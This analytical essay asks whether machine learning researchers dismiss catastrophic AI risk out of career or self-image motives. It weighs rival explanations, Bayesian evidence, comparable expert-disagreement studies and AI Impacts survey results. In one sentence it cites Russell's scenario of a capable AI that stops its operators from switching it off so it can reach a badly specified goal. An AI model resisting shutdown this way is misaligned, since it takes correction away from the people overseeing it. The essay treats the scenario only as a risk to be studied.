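# Who in machine learning worries about AI risk, and whether the pattern shows defensive dismissal

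## The claim that researchers dismiss AI risk defensively

The defensiveness hypothesis is the claim that machine learning researchers discount catastrophic AI risk partly because accepting it would threaten their work, income or self-image. These researchers disagree enormously about how dangerous AI could become. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who puts it at effectively zero. The hypothesis is one attempt to explain how experts with access to the same published research can disagree so much.

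### Terms

Catastrophic AI risk here means the chance that AI causes human extinction, lasting human disempowerment or a disaster of similar scale. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell gives the standard example of a machine far more capable than its operators that pursues a fixed objective they specified badly, and stops them from switching it off because it cannot reach the objective once it is off. A researcher can worry a great deal about harms outside this definition, such as biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes, and still find extinction far-fetched.

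Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased by a wish for a particular answer. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular one. In her account, a directional goal affects the search for reasons. For example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. Their conclusion feels objective to them because they don't notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that might persuade a neutral observer, and strong evidence often makes them accept conclusions they don't want.

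An experiment that Kunda published in 1987 shows the effect. Her subjects read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine, consumption made no such difference. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the risks as serious.

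A claim can threaten people's professional identity, even if they have no money at stake, when it implies that the work they draw their sense of worth from is harmful. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers of the past three decades, told TIME in 2023 that the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

The hypothesis is that researchers with the same evidence and the same grasp of the arguments would rate the risk higher if they had less to lose. This is a causal claim, and nobody can directly observe the comparison it depends on. In the weak version, motive shifts some researchers' opinions somewhat. In the strong version, motive explains most low estimates, so most of the people who now put the risk near zero would put it well above zero if they had nothing to lose.

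The weak and strong forms of the claim need very different amounts of evidence. Given Kunda's review, we should expect something close to the weak form in any profession, including AI research. The weak form could be true even if most sceptics have good reasons for their view. On the strong form, the reasons sceptics give explain little of why they hold that view. Neither form implies that sceptics are lying, since motivated reasoners believe what they say.

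### Who made the charge

The charge that researchers deny AI risk predates the current AI boom. Yampolskiy says he first used the term "AI risk denier" in a 2015 paper, a year after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the risk argument to a wide audience. The best-known version of the charge appeared in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* by Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook. In a magazine article drawn from the book, Russell complained that he had hoped for serious debate, but instead "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial."

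Russell then offered mostly rebuttals of arguments he had read in articles or heard at conferences from well-known AI researchers. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another was that machines have never killed millions of people and so, by induction, never will. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) recounts that he collected such arguments in the book under the title "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". In the book, he added that he had yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would pose a serious risk.

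Russell raises motive mainly when discussing a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI's future. The report called superhuman robots probably impossible. Russell found no argument or evidence for this in the report and wrote that he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to close ranks against perceived attacks on AI. He thought it odd to defend a field by insisting that it would never succeed. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because Russell inferred the motive from a missing argument and presented it as a suspicion. The motive he named was also group loyalty, which is different from protecting a salary or career. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell also granted that some of the deniers' reasons were substantial, while others looked like wishful thinking. His position is therefore closer to the weak form of the hypothesis than to the strong one.

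In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy called the conflict of interest among AI developers "unquestionable" because their careers, reputations, funding, prestige and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI. He compared the industry with tobacco and oil companies, and quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He added that people may also resist the news that a machine will soon outdo them because it threatens their self-worth.

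The tobacco and oil comparison fits the hypothesis badly. Yampolskiy himself said the oil companies rejected public concern "despite knowing better", which is deceit, whereas Sinclair's line describes a person who really fails to see. Yampolskiy also placed conflict of interest last among six sources of scepticism, and several of the others have nothing to do with motive, such as expertise in another branch of AI, ignorance of the literature on risk, and familiarity with only the weaker versions of the argument. His language is strong, but he did not claim that motive accounts for most scepticism. He based the charge on historical analogy and did not measure what sceptics stood to lose.

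In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio recalled reading a preprint of Russell's book. He had followed the argument intellectually without taking in what it meant for his career, and he went on feeling good about his research while "somehow looking the other way" on catastrophic outcomes. He wrote that accepting the risk means questioning the value of one's work and of oneself, and that people will tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassurance.

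This is the best testimony for the hypothesis, but it fits more than one explanation. Bengio also reports that in those years he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. Someone who believed that and had no stake in the field might have been just as relaxed. The performance of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed his mind, and he then put human-level AI at 5 to 20 years away with 90% confidence. He revised his view within months, even though he had as much to lose as almost anyone in the field. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers' stake in their work is strong enough to keep most low risk estimates in place. But this is one man's account of changing his mind, and it can't be taken to represent researchers who didn't change theirs. Bengio asked people on both sides to look for self-serving bias in their own certainty.

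### The charge in reverse

Sceptics also question the motives of those who worry about AI risk. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, published in MIT Technology Review a poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. One anonymous fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and said he saw threats to humanity everywhere because his institute existed to find them. This is Yampolskiy's reasoning applied to the other side, since it explains a person's view of the risk by what his position depends on.

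By 2026 the main target had become the companies. That September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the heads of both companies called for slower development. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, dismissed the episode as a "wave of PR". According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, he suggested that the industry had played up catastrophe before, partly to influence regulation and partly for publicity. The investor Steve Eisman thinks AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and want a crisis that will produce rules favouring the largest of them.

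Other critics see the warnings as publicity. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who warn of extinction are announcing that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Michael Serazio made a similar case in October 2026 in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* extends the complaint to the whole industry, arguing that enthusiasts and doomsayers both proclaim the technology's awesome power. The promotion explanation is the general view that people near the frontier of AI overstate risk because it makes their work look powerful or important.

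Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies directly that warnings of extinction fail as marketing, because they invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations and planned share listings. This reply works better against Seymour than against Eisman. In Eisman's account, the companies want some regulation and would only have misjudged how much they might get. The reply also doesn't cover individuals, who can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs by denouncing their employers, as the article concedes.

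Each account of motive can be used to dismiss the other. Russell had cited Ng's old comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars as an example of the arguments he was attacking, so someone who believes the defensiveness hypothesis can call Ng's remarks about publicity defensive too, and Ng can attribute that person's claims to a desire for publicity. What they say about each other can't settle which account is right.

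### Why motive does not settle the risk

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of the evidence for it. Kunda's heavy caffeine consumers had a motive to doubt the article they read, but that motive is not evidence about whether caffeine harms women, which medical studies have to determine. Similarly, proof that researchers dismiss AI risk to protect their careers would not show how large the risk is. Big Technology makes the same point about people who profit from warning about AI, writing that the profit "doesn't invalidate the warnings."

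Researchers' motives do matter when someone cites their lack of worry as a reason not to worry. The weight of a researcher's statement that the risk is low depends on how much more likely the researcher is to make it when the risk is low than when it is high. A researcher with a strong enough motive would be equally likely to make it in either case, so the statement would be no evidence about the risk and a listener should ignore it. That does not give the listener a reason to think the risk is high.

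Expert testimony became central to this debate early on. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes how critics first replied that only internet cranks believed in the danger. When Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and many academics said they were concerned, critics replied that no real expert in AI agreed, which gave both sides reason to count experts. Etzioni meant his 2016 poll to correct the surveys in Bostrom's book. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that the poll had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Etzioni had treated any answer beyond 25 years, which was Russell's own answer, as a sign that the respondent saw no threat.

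Once expert opinion counted as evidence, critics had a reason to attack the experts' motives, but an individual's motives are hard to determine. A researcher might estimate the risk at 1% after careful thought or out of a wish to keep their job. Asking them is little help, because people do not notice when a wish is driving their reasoning. An outsider can instead compare groups that have more and less to lose and see whether their opinions differ.

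Kunda also warns about this method in her review. In a 1965 study, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on the health risks of smoking less persuasive than non-smokers did. The smokers may have thought smoking was fairly safe before reading it, so their response was not necessarily motivated reasoning. Groups of AI researchers can likewise differ in what they already believe or have read. Field found that the least concerned experts in his sample were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research.

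Surveys and signed statements allow such comparisons. Surveys record the probabilities, ratings or worries that researchers report, along with facts such as their field or employer. Signed statements show who was willing to publicly endorse a given sentence about AI risk.

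## What the hypothesis predicts and what rival explanations predict

A gap in concern between two groups of researchers supports the defensiveness hypothesis only if that gap is more likely when defensiveness affects researchers' views than when it doesn't. It is best to decide which gaps meet this condition before looking at any survey of AI researchers, because someone who already suspects defensiveness can find it in almost any result.

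### What defensiveness predicts

If dismissal is defensive, then among researchers who know the same things, those with more to lose in career, income or standing should report less concern.

The defensive-dismissal hypothesis predicts that concern falls with seniority, because senior researchers have more past work to defend. A professor who took AI risk seriously would have to reassess thirty years spent improving learning algorithms, whereas a first-year doctoral student could easily switch topics.

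The argument for AI risk most directly implicates researchers who build ever more capable general systems, since it implies that their successes bring the danger closer. Someone who trains software to spot crop disease can accept the argument and carry on working. Safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI under control, lose nothing by accepting it and may gain funding. If researchers dismiss the risk defensively, concern should be lowest among the builders of general systems and highest among safety researchers.

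Company researchers often hold shares whose value depends on selling AI, and most academics do not, so the hypothesis predicts less concern in industry than in academia. It predicts the least concern at the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general models, because their employees have the largest financial stake and the most direct responsibility.

Privately concluding that AI might kill everyone can damage a researcher's self-image immediately, but it costs them money only if they act on it, for example by resigning or by supporting rules that slow the industry down. An honest answer in an anonymous survey doesn't affect pay, so such a survey is a better test of the self-image part of the hypothesis than of the income part.

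### What the rivals predict

The exposure explanation is that concern differs because some researchers know the risk arguments or the newest systems better. It assumes that knowing more tends to make people more worried. Safety researchers and employees of frontier labs, who can use new models before anyone else, should then be very concerned. Industry researchers should be more concerned than academics wherever they see the strongest systems first. Seniority matters only indirectly, because younger researchers trained when the risk arguments were already well known. They might therefore be more concerned, but the difference should shrink among people who have read the same things.

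On the selection explanation, people's existing level of concern leads them into certain research areas or employers. A student who fears catastrophe goes into safety research, while one who finds the idea silly goes into something else. Frontier laboratories could have very worried or very relaxed staff, depending on whom they attract. Senior researchers might be less concerned because worried colleagues left the field years earlier. Unlike its rivals, this explanation predicts that people's opinions should already differ before they take the job and should change little afterwards.

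The promotion explanation predicts the opposite bias, with people near the frontier overstating the risk. If it is right, frontier employees should voice the most concern, people in industry should voice more than academics, and executives who speak for a company should voice more than junior staff. The effect should be larger in public statements than in anonymous answers, because anonymous answers don't work as advertising.

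Researchers can also disagree honestly about unsettled technical questions, such as whether current methods will lead to human-level AI, how soon, and how hard such a system would be to control. If this explains the differences in concern, academics and company researchers who give the same answers to these questions should be about equally worried. This is hard to test cleanly because a researcher might adopt a comforting forecast for defensive reasons, such as believing that human-level AI is a century away to avoid thinking about catastrophe.

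| Explanation | Seniority | Research area | Employer | Closeness to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensiveness | Senior researchers less concerned | Builders of general systems least concerned, safety researchers most | Industry less concerned than academia | Frontier employees least concerned |
| Exposure | Younger researchers perhaps more concerned; little gap at equal familiarity | Safety researchers and users of the newest models most concerned | Industry more concerned where it sees new systems first | Frontier employees more concerned |
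| Selection | Senior researchers less concerned if worried colleagues left | Safety researchers most concerned, and already so before they entered | Depends on whom companies attract | Differs from one laboratory to another |
| Promotion | Leaders voice more concern than junior staff | Builders of general systems voice more concern | Industry voices more concern than academia | Frontier employees voice the most, especially in public |
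| Honest technical disagreement | No gap at equal forecasts | Gaps follow technical forecasts | No gap at equal forecasts | More concern only with forecasts of faster progress or harder control |

Defensiveness, exposure and selection all predict that safety researchers worry most, so finding that they do would be nearly useless for telling these explanations apart. A finding that younger researchers worry more has much the same problem.

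Comparing frontier employees with other groups is far more informative. The simple defensiveness hypothesis predicts that frontier employees worry least, while the exposure and promotion explanations predict that they worry most. Finding that they worry most would count against defensiveness, but it wouldn't show whether they know more, joined because they were worried, or exaggerate.

### Where the hypothesis stretches

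These predictions depend on assumptions about what people find threatening, and a defender of the hypothesis can change those assumptions. Seniority is the simplest case. Thirty years in a field make a person more invested in it, but they also bring tenure, savings and a reputation that can survive an unpopular opinion. A doctoral student has less past work to defend but much more to fear from annoying a supervisor. A defender can therefore use senior researchers' investment to explain why they are less concerned, or their security to explain why they are more concerned.

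The hypothesis can fit even more outcomes when it is applied to closeness to the frontier. A frontier employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may also believe that somebody will build the technology anyway, that other companies would be more careless, and that their own laboratory must therefore stay in the lead. This belief protects their self-image, because they can admit the danger, keep the job and think of it as a public service. Motive would then affect their opinions about slowing down rather than their probability estimate, and they should be more hostile to a pause than an academic who gives the same 20%.

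This idea about how people justify their work is reasonable and may be true. But if someone uses it to defend the hypothesis, high risk estimates from employees at frontier companies count as defensiveness, just as low ones would have. If an employee also favours a slowdown, the defender can add that a pause binding every company would preserve the employer's lead. No answer the employee could give would then count against the hypothesis, so none can support it either.

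The remedy is to choose one version of the hypothesis in advance. The most natural version predicts that, among researchers who know the arguments about equally well, those in industry give lower probabilities of catastrophe than academics, frontier lab employees give lower ones still, and builders of general systems give lower ones than researchers in narrower areas. Seniority deserves less weight because the hypothesis doesn't clearly predict whether senior researchers would give higher or lower probabilities. The idea that frontier lab employees admit the risk and rationalise their work is better treated as a separate hypothesis. Testing it requires data on attitudes to slowing down, since neither a high nor a low probability of catastrophe would support it.

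### How much a result should change our minds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the alternative is true. To update, we multiply the odds we held beforehand by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(result if defensiveness) ÷ P(result if rivals)

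A result can matter a good deal without refuting any of the explanations. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose defensiveness and its rivals start at even odds, and a large survey then finds no gap in concern between industry and academia. If that result had a probability of 0.2 under defensiveness and 0.6 under the rivals, the ratio is one third, so the odds become 1 to 3 and the probability of defensiveness falls from 50% to 25%.

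The same example shows the drawback of stretching the hypothesis. Suppose the fixed form of the defensiveness hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.75 to industry being less concerned, 0.2 to no gap, and 0.05 to industry being more concerned. Suppose the rival explanations together assign 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If industry is less concerned, the likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.2, or 3.75, which is fairly strong support for defensiveness. If industry is more concerned, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25.

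In another version of the hypothesis, company researchers protect their self-image by admitting the risk. If this version reverses the prediction, it gives a probability of 0.75 to industry being more concerned and 0.05 to industry being less concerned. A defender who chooses between the versions after seeing the survey will claim a ratio of 3.75 whichever group is more concerned. Someone who gave both versions equal weight beforehand would put 0.4 on each direction, compared with 0.2 for the rival explanations. The correct ratio would then be 2, so allowing for both versions nearly halves the support that a gap can provide. Even 2 is probably too high if industry turns out to be more concerned, because exposure and promotion both predict that result and the rivals should therefore get more than 0.2 for it.

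Ratios from different surveys can be multiplied only if the surveys are independent under each hypothesis. Two surveys sent to the same list of conference authors share many of the same faults, so a second finding of no gap should not lower the odds all the way from 1:3 to 1:9. Also, if motive lowers a typical estimate by only one percentage point, a survey of a few hundred people will probably miss it, and finding no gap becomes almost as likely under defensiveness as under the rival explanations. Such comparisons can therefore provide evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, that motive explains most low estimates, but very little against the weak form.

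### Gaps between scientists in other fields

Social scientists have studied how experts' views on nuclear waste, toxic chemicals and nanotechnology vary by employer and speciality. The views differed in the direction that defensiveness predicts, so these studies give some idea of what a positive result would look like in AI.

In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) studied 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those at universities or in state and local government tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than did business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private research laboratories. This difference held independently of field of research. Life scientists also perceived more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers.

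*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report for Sandia National Laboratories by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, appears to describe the same sample. The researchers wrote to 1,513 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, and about two thirds replied. Both states had large federal facilities that produced or used nuclear materials, so federal scientists there plausibly had a stake in the answer. On a scale from 1 for extreme risk to 5 for none, the scientists gave the permanent storage of nuclear waste an average of 3.16, compared with 2.26 among the general public. About a quarter of the scientists saw extreme risk or a lot of risk in permanent storage, and 43% saw slight risk or none.

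With a thousand respondents, a statistical test can detect quite small differences, so the employer result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of a large effect. In their summary, Barke and Jenkins-Smith described an association between employer and perceived risk and did not attribute it to motive. Values are an alternative explanation, since life scientists, who saw more risk, also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) had proposed that worry about new technologies among some elite groups was partly a stand-in for ideological criticism of American society, an explanation that questions the motives of the people who worry. But Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was an important indicator of perceived risk among state legislators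 and not among scientists, so a simple split between left and right does little to explain why the scientists disagreed.

The toxicology results look more like motivated reasoning. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology, asking among other things whether they agreed that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) reports that 22% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government employees, although all were trained in the same science.

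In a shorter version of the article, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (Neil is Kraus's later name) note that industry toxicologists were in general somewhat more confident than other experts that animal tests predict effects on humans. They became less confident than the others only when the test pointed to cancer. This resembles Kunda's caffeine experiment, where the extra scepticism also appeared only when the risk was serious.

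In Canada, Slovic and colleagues repeated the comparison by post in 1993 and received 150 replies from the 490 members of the national toxicology society. This table gives the percentage of each group that agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |

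Agreement fell in every group once the statement mentioned cancer. Some of that fall has an honest technical reason. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a 1994 survey of the British Toxicology Society, with 312 replies, in which 85.5% of toxicologists thought animal cancer studies overestimate human risk because some of the effects occur only at high doses. But agreement dropped by 26 points in industry, against 13 among academics and 12 among government employees, and that extra fall needs a further explanation. An overall comparison of industry and academia would have mixed the general doubt about cancer studies with whatever is specific to industry.

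Motive could explain that extra fall, but the Canadian samples were small. Each employer group had only 37 to 60 people, so the 16-point gap between industry and academia has a standard error of roughly 10 points. Chance could produce a gap of that size, although the match with the American pattern makes this less likely. The groups also differed in experience. Academics had done more animal and laboratory-dish experiments and less risk assessment, while industry toxicologists had done more work with human subjects and product testing. People who work with human data may learn that animal results often don't carry over to humans, which would be an exposure effect. Slovic and colleagues concluded that employer had a real effect and that finding its causes would require research designed for the purpose.

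Neil and colleagues used the phrase "affiliation bias", but they called it a natural outgrowth of scientific ambiguity and did not accuse industry toxicologists of protecting their employers. The two ideas are compatible, since wishes can more easily influence a judgement when the evidence is unclear, as can training and general outlook. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* similarly warns that worldviews and values affect scientists' opinions about risk, particularly at the limits of their expertise. Catastrophic AI risk lies at those limits for everyone, so we should expect sizeable gaps between groups of AI researchers even if nobody is being defensive.

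In 2007 Powell published interviews with 20 scientists in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some developed new nanomaterials, and others studied effects on health and the environment. Most developers saw no new or substantial risks, while most of the health and environmental scientists worried that there might be some. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017) reports that Powell explained the difference by the roles scientists take on in society, as agents of technological progress or as advocates of public health. Powell also pointed to the groups' different training and the different information they came across. A role is close to what the defensiveness hypothesis means by self-image, but a scientist can adopt a role without dismissing evidence to protect it.

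Johansson and Boholm reached a similar result by observing scientists at work. Johansson spent a year at laboratories in Sweden and another in California, and interviewed 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists. The nanoscientists played down the risks and talked about their materials with affection, while the toxicologists emphasized how unpredictable the materials were. Both groups followed the same norms of laboratory safety. The affection fits the idea that people defend what they have made, though Johansson and Boholm attributed the contrast mainly to disciplinary culture.

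Interviews can't show how large such a gap is across a profession. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 404 American and Canadian experts. Among scientists and engineers who developed nanomaterials, 61% thought the benefits greatly outweighed the risks, compared with 44% of health and safety scientists and 28% of regulators. On an index of perceived risk that combined 14 uses and situations, the developers scored 0.27 standard deviations below the safety scientists and 0.46 below the regulators. These differences are modest. Group membership accounted for about 4% of the variation in perceived risk, so most disagreement was within groups.

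Experts with more recent degrees also saw slightly more risk, as the defensiveness hypothesis predicts. The standardised coefficient was only 0.09, so a degree about 11 years more recent went with an increase of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in perceived risk. Beaudrie and colleagues interpreted this as an effect of experience on the job and did not mention that people with longer careers have more invested in the field.

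The gap between expert groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for gender, education, year of degree, discipline and employer. They concluded that individual attitudes explained the differences better than group membership did. Attitudes were much better predictors, especially how risky a person considered other technologies, such as nuclear power and pesticides. This counts against the simple explanation that developers play down only the technology they work on, but it doesn't rule out motive. About 85% of the developers worked only in the physical sciences, compared with 14% of the safety scientists and 6% of the regulators. Adjusting for discipline therefore removes much of the difference in what the groups had at stake along with the difference in training, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the original gap.

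## What the surveys ask and who answers them

Most of the evidence on how machine learning researchers view catastrophe comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### Whom AI Impacts surveys

Grace's team surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Until 2023 these were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The team then added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied in October 2023. Earlier rounds were much smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022 (AI Impacts, *Advanced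 AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

Publication is a fair test of who does research, but it is odd that a doctoral student who co-authored one accepted paper gets an invitation and an engineer who trains the largest models doesn't, because the engineer's company no longer publishes.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers. The team analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

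### The questions about catastrophe

Grace's team keeps the survey short by giving most questions to a random subset of respondents, so those questions get fewer answers. Some critics mistook this for people skipping questions about extinction, but almost everyone answered two questions on the subject.

One of these questions went to all respondents in the same form. It asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports averages of 23% for "extremely good", 29% for "on balance good", 21% for roughly neutral, 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the last outcome was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave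 it at least 10%.

Near the end, each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version concerned the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a limit of 100 years.

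| Question in the 2023 round | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same from AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The question about control produced the highest answers, even though loss of control is only one way AI could destroy humanity and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. Chance alone may explain this. Answers tend to bunch at round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents give 10% or more. That share was 47% on one question and 51% on the other, and random samples of this size can easily differ by four points.

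Concern seems to have risen by only a few percentage points between 2023 and 2024, although the most quoted result of the 2024 round is a doubling. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered in 2024 gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. When the 2023 answers are pooled in the same way, about 47% gave at least 10%.

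These figures cover more than extinction. Grace notes as a limitation in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between literal extinction and similarly bad outcomes. Some respondents described disasters other than extinction in their comments. A headline that researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone is therefore an overstatement.

### How far wording moves the answers

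A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question. Grace's team deliberately tests for these effects and has found very large ones on questions about timing. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047. A different random group, asked about every occupation instead, gave even odds by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 2024 round had a similar gap, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

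Even the format of a question affects the answers. Some respondents received a fixed probability, such as 50%, and estimated the number of years. Others received a fixed number of years and estimated the probability. Even odds of high-level machine intelligence were 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

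Answers to the extinction questions look steadier, since the share giving at least 10% stayed between 41% and 51%, but those three versions are worded almost identically. The question about five outcomes differs more, and its mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question. If anything, the mean for "extremely bad" should be higher, because respondents to that question had to assume that very powerful AI will exist. Perhaps some of them think of lasting disempowerment as only "on balance bad". Perhaps people also give a smaller number when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes than when they consider one frightening possibility alone.

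Other surveys have produced lower or barely comparable figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" outcome. They also cite Michael and colleagues, who asked language researchers in 2022 whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed. That figure can't be turned into a probability, since people may differ on whether a 1% chance counts as plausible.

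The largest framing effect on record comes from members of the public. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answer as "1 in" some number. If AI researchers reacted similarly, a median of 5% would mean very little. Grace doubts that they would. She argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, but many respondents gave 10% or much more. Her argument is persuasive about what respondents meant to say, but it doesn't show that they would keep to their number after seeing the lightning example, and AI Impacts has not reported trying that on researchers.

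Framing effects distort comparisons between groups less than they distort the figures themselves. If a question's wording doubles everyone's answer, the ratio between academics' and industry researchers' answers stays the same. But wording may affect some groups more than others. A researcher who has never thought about extinction probably relies more on cues in the question than one who settled on an estimate years ago, so part of any gap between them could come from how the question was asked.

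### The complaint about wording and funders

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 round for asking about extinction in a way that promotes the idea. It also connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The movement's critics say this focus distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on AI risk.

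Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, who receive $50 each so that people without strong opinions will take part. She writes that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then put the bias back in.

This is a good answer to a charge of deliberate rigging, which few critics would make explicitly, but a weaker one to the suspicion that funders who worry about AI choose researchers who also worry, and that such researchers find it natural to ask about extinction. Kunda's work on motivated reasoning applies as much to people who write surveys as to people who answer them.

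Outsiders can inspect the survey without settling the question of motive. Grace and colleagues have published the questions and the anonymised data, and the wording has hardly changed since 2016. Tom Adamczewski reworked the 2023 data for *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and released code for repeating the analysis. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

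The complaint about wording is still partly valid. Respondents who have never considered extinction must come up with a number on the spot, and answering 0% may feel reckless once the survey has raised the possibility. The survey records what researchers say when asked about catastrophe. Learning whether they already think about it would require a question that doesn't mention it.

### Probability, priority and dismissal

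University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the loudest voices in public debate, with their extreme promises and threats, reflected what researchers think. Respondents described their concerns in their own words, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

This 3% is compatible with the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, because the surveys asked different questions. A homeowner can believe that a flood has a 10% chance of destroying the house some day and still mention the mortgage when asked about worries. Portfolio makes the same point about researchers, who may take an extreme risk seriously while other problems are more prominent in their daily concerns.

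AI Impacts' own data support this reading. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only 46% and 43% said the same of two scenarios involving powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, even though half the sample gave catastrophe a 10% chance or more. If each respondent had been allowed to name only one worry, few would have named extinction.

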